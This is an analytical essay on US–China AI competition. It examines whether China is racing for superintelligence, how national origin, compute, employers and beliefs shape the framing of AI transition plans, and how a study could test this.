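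The reply also assumes that late capability would be decisive. Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real, but he doubts that superintelligence would let either disable the other's nuclear weapons. Recursive self-improvement could prove him wrong if each gain makes the next one easier. If the gains diminish, as Arbel and Tokson expect, a follower that starts recursive self-improvement later can catch up.

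### How talk of a race could start one

Even if China isn't racing now, Americans could persuade it to begin. The mechanism is what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself looks like a threat to another. It has four steps:

1. One government announces a race or acts as if it were in one.
2. The other concludes that the threat is greater than it had thought.
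3. It speeds up its own programme.
4. The first government takes this as proof that it was right and speeds up again.

The United States has publicly announced a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House then published its plan for "Winning the Race", and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues point out that American policy has been less consistent than the slogans, since a government determined to win above all else would not have approved the H200 sales. China's 2017 plan set off much of the early alarm in Washington, so it is arguable which side announced the race first.

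There is some evidence that American words and actions changed opinion in China. The Action Plan came out while the analyst Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, though the speaker was well placed to know. Triolo finds that the new Five-Year Plan focuses more on security than the previous one, which officials wrote before America's broad chip controls. But chip controls would have alarmed Beijing even without American talk of a "race", so this shift is mostly evidence about the effect of American actions.

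China has clearly sped up its drive for technological self-reliance. Schaefer thinks the controls are pushing Beijing to get more work out of the chips it has, and the plan calls for "decisive breakthroughs" in core technologies. An interviewee quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* goes further, arguing that the controls forced Chinese chip companies to coordinate and so to advance very rapidly. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and nobody can observe how fast it would have grown without the controls. More importantly, the visible reaction to the controls has been this drive for self-reliance, and China has not started a known crash programme to build superintelligence.

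Chinese advances have strengthened the case in Washington for developing AI quickly. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks at the White House said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's order on AI safety. But Trump had already cancelled the order, and American companies would have been racing each other even without Chinese competition.

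How far spending escalates depends on how strongly each country reacts to the other. If the United States raised its AI spending by $100 billion, and each country then answered the other's latest increase with one half as large, China would add $50 billion, the United States $25 billion, China $12.5 billion, and so on. The increases would soon fade out, leaving American spending about $133 billion higher and Chinese spending about $67 billion higher. But if each country matched the other's increase in full, the increases would never stop. So far, China's reaction looks strong in chips and weak in training very large models.

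Rendall and colleagues wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, largely to warn against starting this loop. They judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and that the United States would be foolish to provoke it. They argue that America might lose the race, and that it might also start a war, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. Triolo describes one way such a war could start. If Beijing came to believe that American companies were close to AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might move against the island.

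Rendall and his co-authors think that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to attack a rival's programme to stop superintelligence from being built. The same disbelief leads such leaders to neglect the danger of losing control. Warning Beijing about superintelligence could therefore make it more careful or more frightened of American laboratories, and probably both, which is awkward for critics of the race story.

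Their remedy avoids some of this problem. They want the United States to share its AI safety research, much as it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. If Chorzempa is right that Chinese companies expect to borrow American solutions to safety problems, many of them would use the shared research.

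### What would settle the question

No single document is likely to reveal Beijing's intentions, but a race for superintelligence would have visible costs that ordinary competition doesn't.

| What to watch | If Beijing were racing for dominance | If it were competing in the ordinary way | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best chips | One or two state-backed projects get most of them | Many companies share them | Many companies share them, but the state is exploring very large clusters |
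| The strongest models | Developers keep them secret | Developers publish or sell them | Developers publish many, but Beijing has considered limits on foreign access |
| Leading scientists | The state cuts them off from foreign colleagues | They travel and publish freely | They still publish, but Reuters reported that China told AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States |
| Imported chips | China takes all it can get | China balances imports against Huawei's interests | China delayed the H200 and then licensed it case by case |

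Chip allocation is the most useful of these signs, because a government would struggle to hide the electricity and construction that a huge training project needs. Secrecy is harder to interpret, because a company may close its models to make money, and a government may keep its scientists at home for fear that America will recruit or arrest them.

The evidence supports the claims that China competes in AI and that some of its companies are pursuing AGI. It doesn't support the claim that the state is racing for permanent dominance through superintelligence, although several of the signs have moved in that direction since 2025. Washington could learn more by offering a specific, verifiable limit on training that would bind both countries equally. A refusal would prove little, since Beijing might refuse because it distrusts American inspectors. Accepting the limit and letting inspectors in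 would be evidence against a race, because a state racing for superintelligence would most want to keep its freedom to train beyond that limit.

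## How well country predicts framing

An author's country does not fully determine how they frame the arrival of advanced AI. Some Americans want to beat China and others want a treaty with it, while the Chinese government uses competitive language at home that it leaves out of its diplomacy. Country could still help predict framing. If it does, someone who knows only where a plan comes from should guess its framing correctly more often than someone who knows nothing about it.

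Several groups of researchers have compared AI policy texts across countries, but none specifically tested how well an author's country predicts the framing of AI transition plans. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the groups measured different things.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Commentators often divide the world into an American model built on innovation, a European one built on regulation and a Chinese one directed by the state. In *How countries write their AI futures*, an LSE Business Review article, Antoine and Chalmers checked whether national AI strategies fit this division. They took the latest main strategy of each of 56 countries from a database they co-founded and scored each strategy on how much weight it gave to ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, the workforce and climate. They then grouped the countries with the most similar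 scores.

| Group | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, with climate and data | United States, Britain, Australia, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh, Ethiopia |
| Balanced, leaning towards ethics and regulation | France, Germany, Canada, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Balanced, leaning towards the economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Argentina |
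| Little emphasis on any theme | Finland, Cyprus, United Arab Emirates, Jamaica, Malawi |

The groups cut across all three supposed blocs. EU members appear in every group, and few people would say that India or Japan follows a Chinese model. The United States' placement also depends on which document is used. Antoine and Chalmers used the White House's 2025 Action Plan, but they note that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country in a different group.

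Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, found sharp differences between the same three powers. They examined which words appear near "safety" in official texts from the EU, the United States and China published between 2023 and 2025, counting how often two words appeared together within a sliding 15-word window.

In the European texts, "safety" appears in 1,626 windows and "health" in 975. The published scores imply about 7,450 windows in total, so chance alone would put the two words together in about 213 of them. They actually share 715. Guo and Zhang convert such counts into a score:

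score = ln(observed ÷ expected) ÷ −ln(share of all windows that contain both words)

A score of 0 means two words appear together no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. "Safety" and "health" score 0.52. In the American texts, the closest words to "safety" are "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese texts, the closest word to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, is "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order.

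Guo and Zhang's American result is fragile. When a 15-word window moves one word at a time, a word that occurs once appears in 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 of the American windows, which suggests that each occurs only once in the processed texts. By the same calculation, "health" occurs at least 65 times in the European set and "stability" at least nine times in the Chinese one.

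The sets also contain different kinds of document. The European set includes the AI Act, a product safety law that is bound to mention health, while the American set includes President Biden's executive order on AI. Some of the contrast may therefore come from comparing a statute with an executive order. The double meaning of *anquan* probably explains some of the Chinese result, since texts on national security often mention stability.

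Even if Guo and Zhang are right, their findings are compatible with those of Antoine and Chalmers. Two strategies could each spend a fifth of their pages on safety, one on certifying medical software and the other on keeping rumours off the internet. Measuring how much attention each theme gets would group them together, while analysing the neighbouring words would separate them. Antoine and Chalmers also grouped 56 countries by their scores, whereas Guo and Zhang chose three powers in advance and did not test whether, say, French and German texts differ just as much.

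Neither method would detect a race framing, because none of the eight themes is rivalry, national security or international cooperation. A government that promotes innovation to share it with its neighbours would score the same as one that promotes it to get ahead of them. Even the White House's plan for winning the race was placed in a group with Brazil and Bangladesh. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023), an earlier grouping, has a similar limitation because it used attributes such as data management and capacity development.

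Guo and Zhang argue that if governments are regulating different objects, they can't be rivals for a single asset. But two governments can define AI safety quite differently and still want the same chips.

### Ambition, fear and named rivals

Other studies come closer to measuring competition. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched 205 countries and territories for AI strategies and coded 74 national documents. Of these, 59 (80 per cent) list becoming a leader in AI as a goal and only 15 list national security, although governments may deal with security in separate defence documents.

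Four-fifths of the strategies, 59 in all, aim for leadership, so that goal does little to distinguish them. Kenya's strategy is among the 59 if becoming Africa's main AI hub counts as leadership, but that is not a bid for world dominance. Faveri and Bhasin also found that African strategies follow the African Union's priorities closely, perhaps because governments with few AI specialists used the African Union's document as a template. Ten strategies written from one template are weaker evidence of what African governments think than ten written independently.

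Europeans have described AI as a race for years. *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) examines 22 European strategies from September 2017 to February 2020. The Czech strategy describes a "global race for technological dominance", the Belgian one warns that the country risks falling behind, and the Finnish one describes Europe as "very clearly lagging behind". Bucher and her co-authors argue that governments pair such fears with hopeful scenes, such as computers freeing people to spend more time with their families, to make readers feel that they must act soon.

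The researchers who studied the European documents didn't set out to compare nations, and they were struck by how similar the stories were. One explanation they consider is that officials avoid blame by repeating what other governments say. The fear in these documents is mainly of national decline, not of a rival that must be kept behind. They therefore don't contradict the judgement, quoted by Amadori and colleagues but not based on a count, that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West.

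*Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics* (Hine and Floridi, 2022) counts how often American and Chinese AI documents name the other country. The 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, mentions China 205 times. Of four national Chinese documents, only a white paper on technical standards mentions America, and it does so eight times.

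The raw numbers exaggerate the gap because the American report is about 250,000 words long. Mentions of China make up 0.081 per cent of its words, roughly three times the share that mentions of America make up in the white paper (0.025 per cent). A commission on national security also has more reason to discuss rivals than a body that sets standards. Still, the other three Chinese documents don't mention America at all, which is consistent with the idea that American authors are more willing to name their rivals. This doesn't show that they are more competitive, since a government can aim to lead the world without naming the countries it wants to overtake.

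Framing has also differed between American administrations. Hine and Floridi compared an Obama administration research plan with two Trump-era documents based on it. Both later documents used "American" and "leadership" significantly more often.

This is a difficulty for explanations based on national character. In *How national narratives drive AI policy*, a review in the MIT Science Policy Review, Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) attribute the differences between American, Chinese and European policy to stories rooted in each people's history, about who they are and what government should do with technology. They argue that these stories cause friction between pairs of countries, and that cooperation has better prospects on narrow technical subjects. They may be right that officials misread each other for this reason. But any long national history contains stories that could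 support several policies, and American policy changed between Obama and Trump while the country's history stayed the same. A fair test would require writing down each country's story first, then using it to predict policies that nobody had yet seen.

Studies of a single country cannot show whether it is unusual. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism", a belief that American AI companies promote the country's culture, values and interests, in Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. French or Chinese politicians may well talk about their own companies in the same way.

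### An example with sixteen texts

A small calculation illustrates a direct test. It codes 16 texts from the earlier sections as either "competitive" (the race framing and the lead-first plan) or "cooperative" (the shared-problem and access framings).

| Text | Place | Code | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | United States | Competitive | America wins first and then offers China a deal |
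| *Machines of Loving Grace* | United States | Competitive | Democracies get ahead, then induce others to stop competing |
| *America's AI Action Plan* | United States | Competitive | Success is American dominance |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | United States | Competitive (doubtful) | States deter each other with sabotage and compete over chips |
| Anthropic's paper on 2028 | United States | Competitive | Success requires a growing lead over China |
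| MIRI's draft agreement | United States | Cooperative | The same limits bind both superpowers |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | United States | Cooperative | Governments prepare tools for a joint slowdown |
| MAGIC | Europe | Cooperative | One joint laboratory replaces all others |
| *A Narrow Path* | Europe | Cooperative | Joint institutions enforce a ban |
| AI Continent Action Plan | Europe | Cooperative (doubtful) | Europe overcomes its lack of compute and skills |
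| 2017 AI plan | China | Competitive | China gains a first-mover advantage |
| 2025 Action Plan | China | Cooperative | Poorer countries get help to use AI |
| WAICO agreement | China | Cooperative | Members share benefits and skills |
| African Union strategy | Global South | Cooperative | Africa gains compute, skills and a voice |
| BRICS statement | Global South | Cooperative | Every country has a right to develop AI |
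| New Delhi declaration | Global South | Cooperative | Access spreads through voluntary cooperation |

Most of these codes follow from what the authors count as success. Anthropic's 2028 paper has features of both the race framing and the lead-first plan, but it is easy to code because both count as competitive here.

Employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. Senior executives were among the signatories, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces the full text with a count of 1,224 signatures. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They blame competition between companies and between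 countries for making caution difficult, which is a shared-problem framing. The letter counts as American because it addresses the American government and most of the signatories work for American companies, but nobody has published their nationalities.

The code for *Superintelligence Strategy* is one of the two doubtful ones. The paper counts as competitive because it relies on threats between rivals and not on a joint institution, but it would be "mixed" if the example allowed that code.

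"Cooperative" only loosely describes the European Commission's plan for industrial catch-up. But the African Union has much the same ambition, so coding the Commission as competitive and the African Union as cooperative would build the expected answer into the data.

The measure is Goodman and Kruskal's lambda, the share of guessing errors that disappear when the guesser learns the country:

λ = (errors without country − errors with country) ÷ errors without country

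Six of the 16 texts are competitive and ten are cooperative. Without any information about a text, the best guess is always "cooperative", which is wrong six times. Once we know where a text comes from, the best guess is "competitive" for American texts and "cooperative" for the rest, which is wrong only for MIRI's agreement, "Pacing the Frontier" and China's 2017 plan. On this coding, knowing where a text comes from halves the errors from six to three, so lambda is 0.50.

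### How easily the answer moves

Other readers could reasonably choose different codes, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Coding | Competitive texts: US, Europe, China, Global South | Errors without country | Errors with country | Lambda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5, 0, 1, 0 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| AI Continent Action Plan competitive | 5, 1, 1, 0 | 7 | 4 | 0.43 |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* cooperative | 4, 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 4 | 0.20 |
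| Both of these changes | 4, 1, 1, 0 | 6 | 5 | 0.17 |
| China's 2017 plan cooperative | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.60 |

Changing only the label of *Superintelligence Strategy* reduces lambda from 0.50 to 0.20. The coding in the last row is harder to justify, since a first-mover advantage means being ahead of someone, but a coder who required a plan to name its rival might choose it.

The places assigned to the plans are also debatable. One of MAGIC's three authors was at Princeton, and if the proposal counts as American, lambda is 0.33. Lambda is also 0.33 if MAGIC still counts as European and *Situational Awareness* does too, because Aschenbrenner is a German citizen. The Global South is not a country, China belongs to BRICS, and the United States adopted the New Delhi declaration.

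Lambda can also be zero even when framing differs by country. Suppose *Superintelligence Strategy* and one more American text were cooperative instead of competitive. Three of the seven American texts (43 per cent) would then be competitive, compared with one of the other nine (11 per cent). But "cooperative" would be the best guess everywhere, so knowing where a text came from would change no guesses and lambda would be zero. A study should therefore report the shares as well.

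These 16 texts cannot support a general estimate, however they are coded, because they were chosen as prominent examples of each position. If the six competitive labels were assigned at random, five or more would go to American texts only about 2 per cent of the time. In a random sample of plans, that would be fairly strong evidence of a link with country, but here it partly reflects how the examples were chosen. Adding three American proposals for joint limits would reduce lambda from 0.50 to zero, and adding three American plans for beating China would raise it to 0.67.

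The American texts are not independent either. Amodei is connected with three of the seven. He wrote *Machines of Loving Grace*, runs the company that published the paper on 2028, and signed "Pacing the Frontier". These three texts don't all have the same code.

### A study that could answer the question

A better study would begin with every plan that meets a written definition and was published between two fixed dates. Faveri and Bhasin's search of 205 countries and territories is a good model for governments, but a similar search would have to cover companies, institutes and individuals. They coded only strategies they could obtain in English, which would be a serious problem here because the Chinese government keeps most of its competitive language for Chinese readers. The new study should also record whom each text addresses, so that it compares speeches to foreigners only with other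 speeches to foreigners.

Hine and Floridi found more than 400 substantial matches between local Chinese AI plans and a national plan from 2017, and some local governments had copied whole passages. Counting each copy as a separate plan would make China look more uniform and the evidence look stronger than they are. One solution is to treat all texts from the same organisation or template as a single group.

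The coders should not know which country each text came from. An assistant could translate every text into one language, remove author and institution names, and replace "the United States" and "China" with "State A" and "State B", choosing at random which country is A in each text. Coders will still be able to identify the origin of some texts from their content, because only a few governments can propose withholding advanced chips. They should therefore guess each text's origin after coding it. If country predicts framing only in the texts whose origin they guessed correctly, the result may come from the coders' expectations.

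At least two people should code each text separately. Suppose each calls 40 of 100 plans competitive, and they agree on 80 of the 100. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 52 (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52). The coders therefore achieved 28 of the 48 possible agreements beyond chance, or 58 per cent. With agreement that modest, disputes over texts like *Superintelligence Strategy* could change the result, as they do in the example above.

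Coders should also score each issue separately, because a government can compete on one and cooperate on another. *MDAF* (2026), a method for analysing foreign policy texts, has produced evidence that Britain's balance of cooperation and conflict with China varied by issue between 2010 and 2024. An AI plan might get one score for chips and another for safety, with "mixed" allowed for both.

Software could help with a collection of thousands of documents. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a tool that scores how relevant an AI policy is to five subjects, including national security and industrial policy. Those subjects are too broad to identify framing, so the researchers would need to write their own scoring rules and check the results against human coders. A language model might also recognise a well-known plan from its wording, which would reveal its authors'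 country even if the researchers had hidden it.

The study then has to separate the effect of country from the effect of the kind of institution that wrote the text. Suppose that 60 per cent of company plans and 20 per cent of research institute plans are competitive, in both America and Europe. An American sample of 80 company plans and 20 institute plans would be 52 per cent competitive, while a European sample with the opposite mix would be 28 per cent competitive. Country would seem to matter a great deal, even though it has no effect in this example. The study can avoid this error by comparing American companies with European companies and American institutes with European institutes.

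Authors' rank also matters. In *MDAF*'s sample of texts on China, heads of state and national governments account for 81.2 per cent of the Australian texts, so comparing these with another country's texts could partly mean comparing leaders with junior officials.

Researchers also need to match texts by year of publication, because governments and AI both change. Comparing a Chinese plan from 2017 with an American one from 2026 mixes the effect of country with nine years of technical progress. After matching texts by year and institution, researchers could work out the best guess for each country from two-thirds of the collection and count the errors on the remaining third. The 16-text example overstates how well country predicts framing, because its guesses come from the same texts they are meant to predict.

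Even this study would measure only what people publish. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* warns that African strategies often set out visions that their governments can't soon carry out. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that researchers have to infer Chinese intentions from public messages and successive rules, whereas American officials also leave a record of open hearings. American texts can also mislead. Amadori and colleagues quote journalists who spoke in confidence to President Biden's senior officials. The officials were concerned about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but according to the journalists every such conversation came back to keeping China from getting ahead.

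## Other explanations: computing power, employers and beliefs about AI

An author's country correlates with several other things that could explain how they frame a transition plan. American authors live in the country with most of the world's advanced AI chips. Many of them work for companies that use those chips, and they often discuss superintelligence with people who already expect it. If one of these is the real cause, country predicts framing only because it correlates with that cause. Authors from the same country should then frame their plans differently when they differ in access to chips, employers or beliefs about AI.

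### Computing power

A state has little reason to call for winning an AI race if it could not win. If this explains the pattern, most competitive plans would come from the United States and China, while plans from other countries would propose cooperation or access, the best terms a weak state can get.

Some authors in weaker states more or less admit this. Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China* (2025) says that Britain cannot outcompete China in AI, and suggests looking for a "common cause" with China on AI safety. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, describes the contest over the best models as a struggle for hegemony that concerns only the leaders. Other states can get good enough AI without building it, because open models have kept catching up with the best ones within months. These states therefore have a strong interest in keeping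 models open, which the BRICS leaders asked for.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 these two Swedish political scientists surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, with at least 2,000 in each. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favoured innovation or safety, government or company oversight, and national or international rules, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

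People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. If two of the seven publics had differed from the rest by chance, the probability that they would be those of the two leading AI powers is 1 in 21. But the United States and China are also great powers more generally, and their publics might dislike outside rules regardless of their countries' computing power. The preference for international rules was also weak. Across the seven countries, it changed people's choices by about 3 percentage points, compared with 12 points for safety over innovation. The proposals covered workplaces, policing and warfare, and did not mention superintelligence.

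Computing power cannot explain why people in the same country disagree. MIRI's researchers and Aschenbrenner share a country and its supply of chips, but the researchers drafted a treaty and he wrote a plan to win the AI race. A shortage of computing power also doesn't determine which option a state will choose. Britain could try to work with China, support a worldwide ban or join an American coalition, and British authors have proposed all three.

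If strength determines framing, American plans should have become more cooperative and Chinese ones more competitive as the gap between the two countries' best models shrank. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap fell from 12–14 months to two or three. The US government did agree to a dialogue on AI risks in 2026, and Beijing considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. But Anthropic responded to the close competition by asking for tighter chip controls, so a shrinking lead can also make Americans more competitive.

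### Employers and commercial interests

Authors may also describe AI in whatever way helps the organisation that pays them. Yi-Ling Liu, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell have traced how American technology companies use the story of a race with China. Their paper was forthcoming when Liu summarised the research for Transformer in 2026.

The clearest example is the submission that OpenAI sent to the US government in March 2025, when officials were preparing the AI Action Plan. It mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every policy proposal. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and let companies train models on copyrighted work. It would have wanted to train on copyrighted work even if China had no AI industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist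 Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google's submission refers more neutrally to a "global AI competition".

Liu finds the same argument wherever companies wanted contracts or lighter rules. Palantir and Scale AI cited the Chinese threat when they urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and both won large defence contracts. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against a Californian bill on safety testing, with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Responsible Statecraft, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their position when he brings up China. In the same article, Hashim says experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". He is one of the paper's four authors, so his remark isn't independent support for the paper.

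Companies have different interests, so this explanation predicts that Americans will disagree with each other. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports an example from an event that September. Anthropic's Amodei said that selling certain chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, the chief executive of the American chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but thought America would benefit if the world built its AI on American technology. Both appealed to the national interest in ways that suited their companies, since AMD sells chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that would use them.

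In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach looked for industry influence on politicians by analysing six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted statements from the 15 hours of testimony into themes. The recurring ones were AI nationalism, the belief that AI will bring tremendous benefits, and the belief that its development is inevitable. On nationalism, William Dally of Nvidia spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead", and Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

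Leach counts ten industry witnesses but gives the total as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so industry's share was either just under half or a little over three-fifths. She argues that industry representatives laid out the nationalist theme and senators then took it up, but her examples don't establish that order. Senator Coons spoke at the first hearing, Dally at the third, and the executive who warned against copying China's model at the fifth. Senators may have believed much of this already, and companies may have told them what they wanted to hear.

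The employer explanation also fits poorly with "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories wanted ways to slow the work they are paid to do. They need not be selfless to want this, since they too would die in a catastrophe, but it went against their commercial interest. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* accepts that some preparation is justified, though it expresses less confidence than the signatories that automated AI research would be dangerous.

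People also choose employers who share their views. Liu names Tarun Chhabra, later Anthropic's head of national security, among the people behind the Biden administration's chip controls, so Chhabra held much the same view before he joined the company. Comparing companies with research institutes would make it look as if Anthropic had shaped his opinion, when it probably hired him partly because of it.

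### Whether an interested party can be right

In June 2026 OpenAI reported that influence operations linked to China were targeting American debates about AI. In *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, Rosen (2026) connected the report to the dispute over data centres. OpenAI needs data centres and gains if opposition to them looks foreign, which is a reason to ask for its evidence. The company did have evidence, because some of the operators had used its own models, which put it in an unusually good position to know about them.

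The critics of the race story have interests too. Ó hÉigeartaigh had called the story a "dangerous fiction" before the four wrote their paper. Hashim edits Transformer, which published Liu's summary, and Liu is a resident journalist at the Tarbell Center. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder and also funds the Tarbell Center, as the article discloses.

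The same foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links to Anthropic. It also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two research organisations that, by Liu's account, helped shape the Biden administration's strategy of containing China. The foundation therefore supported both the strategy and some of its critics, which suggests that funding does not dictate an author's conclusions. Its funding may still influence which subjects get studied, because its main concern is global catastrophes.

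He and Heeks reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war" and think the story is driven largely by officials' own thinking about security, although they also report the critics' point about commercial interests. If they are right, officials are not just responding to lobbyists, and removing the lobbyists would change less than Liu's article implies.

### Beliefs about superintelligence

People who expect the first country with superintelligence to gain decisive power have a reason to race only if they also think its builders can control it. Americans are divided over both beliefs.

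| | Builders can probably control it | Builders may well lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence would bring decisive power** | Aschenbrenner: win first, then offer China a deal | MIRI: stop everyone from building it |
| **It would not, or is too far off to plan for** | Sriram Krishnan and David Sacks at the White House: spread American technology | Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment: prepare, and stop asking who is winning |

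According to Transformer, Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction", which helps to explain why he measured success by market share. Sheehan is the hardest to place. He doubts that superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear weapons, and he wrote with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar that the world is "nowhere near ready" for what AI will bring, a broader worry than losing control of AI.

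The lower row also has supporters outside America. A writer quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, accepts that AI matters greatly but doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on superintelligence, since it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. Asia Society makes a commercial version of the argument. In 2025 the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month, so being best did not keep customers for long. But customers are much easier to lose than a military advantage, so this is weak evidence about superintelligence.

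A calculation with invented numbers shows how beliefs and computing power work together. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it is worth −10, everyone losing control is worth −100, and a halt that both sides observe is worth 0. Let *w* be the country's chance of winning and *c* the chance that whoever wins loses control. Racing is then worth:

(1 − *c*)(20*w* − 10) − 100*c*

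A country with an 80 per cent chance of winning does better by racing than by accepting the halt if the risk, *c*, is below about 6 per cent. A country with an even chance does better with the halt at any level of risk. So a government with many chips will prefer a halt only if it believes in the danger, while a government with few chips can prefer one even if it doesn't.

The value of stopping also depends on whether the rival stops, as in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game. If the country stops and its rival continues and wins, stopping is worth −10(1 − *c*) − 100*c*. That is less than racing is worth for any country with some chance of winning, as long as *c* is the same whoever builds the system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share MIRI's fear of losing control but chose deterrence, which does not need China's consent. An author's position in the table is therefore not enough to predict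 which remedy they will choose.

Roussel expects the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI to keep rising, which would make more countries prefer a moratorium. He cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. By September 2026, 63 per cent of Americans in a Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). But they were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind, as one would expect if many doubted that China would stop.

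Specialists in both countries hold some of the same beliefs about AI. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compiled public statements by leading American and Chinese experts and found people on both sides who worried about AGI, an intelligence explosion and AI escaping human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects more such statements from China, which MIRI has a reason to look for because its treaty depends on finding willing partners in Beijing. Neither collection is a representative sample, so they don't show how common these beliefs are in either country.

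A survey of Chinese students offers some evidence against the explanation based on beliefs about AI. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Of these, 61 per cent disagreed that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 26 per cent agreed. But only 17 per cent thought AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80 per cent expected it to do more good than harm. More opposed a six-month pause on large AI systems than supported one (43 per cent to 35 per cent), whereas American polls a year earlier had found majorities in favour.

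These students wanted cooperation though they did not much fear catastrophe. They may have had ordinary accidents in mind, or they may have given the approved answer. Corvino and Li note that the question about cooperation was politically sensitive and that respondents had to submit their WeChat IDs to get paid. The students' views on extinction were less likely to get them into trouble, so those answers are probably more reliable.

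Computing power and employers can also shape beliefs about AI. If Zilan Qian is right that Chinese researchers imagine the kind of AGI their country is best equipped to build, then their country's computing power has influenced what they believe. Similarly, an executive whose company depends on selling chips to China has a financial reason to doubt that chips decide the fate of the world. Even if a study found that beliefs best predict framing, researchers would still need to explain where authors got those beliefs.

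### National political culture

The best argument for explaining the plans by nationality starts with loyalty. People who write plans for their own government usually care more about their own country's safety than about a rival's, and few Americans would accept a world run from Beijing just because it was peaceful. Loyalty can also affect what people see as dangerous. Aschenbrenner fears a permanent dictatorship, while Chinese officials fear that foreigners will withhold technology their country needs. Both fears have a basis in recent events.

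National stories about technology may add to this. Graham Webster of Stanford University told Transformer that Americans treat AGI as a "heroic narrative" in which one laboratory reaches the frontier and opens a new era. He sees nothing so messianic in most Chinese discussion. An American and a Chinese engineer could therefore watch the same model improve and draw different conclusions about what it was leading to.

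Political culture also affects what authors can comfortably publish. China restricts what they can publish through law and censorship, but Americans can also be criticized for their proposals. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI in 2026, at an event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". American authors are still free to publish such proposals, as MIRI does, but someone hoping for a job in Washington may decide that it is safer to sign a plan to beat China.

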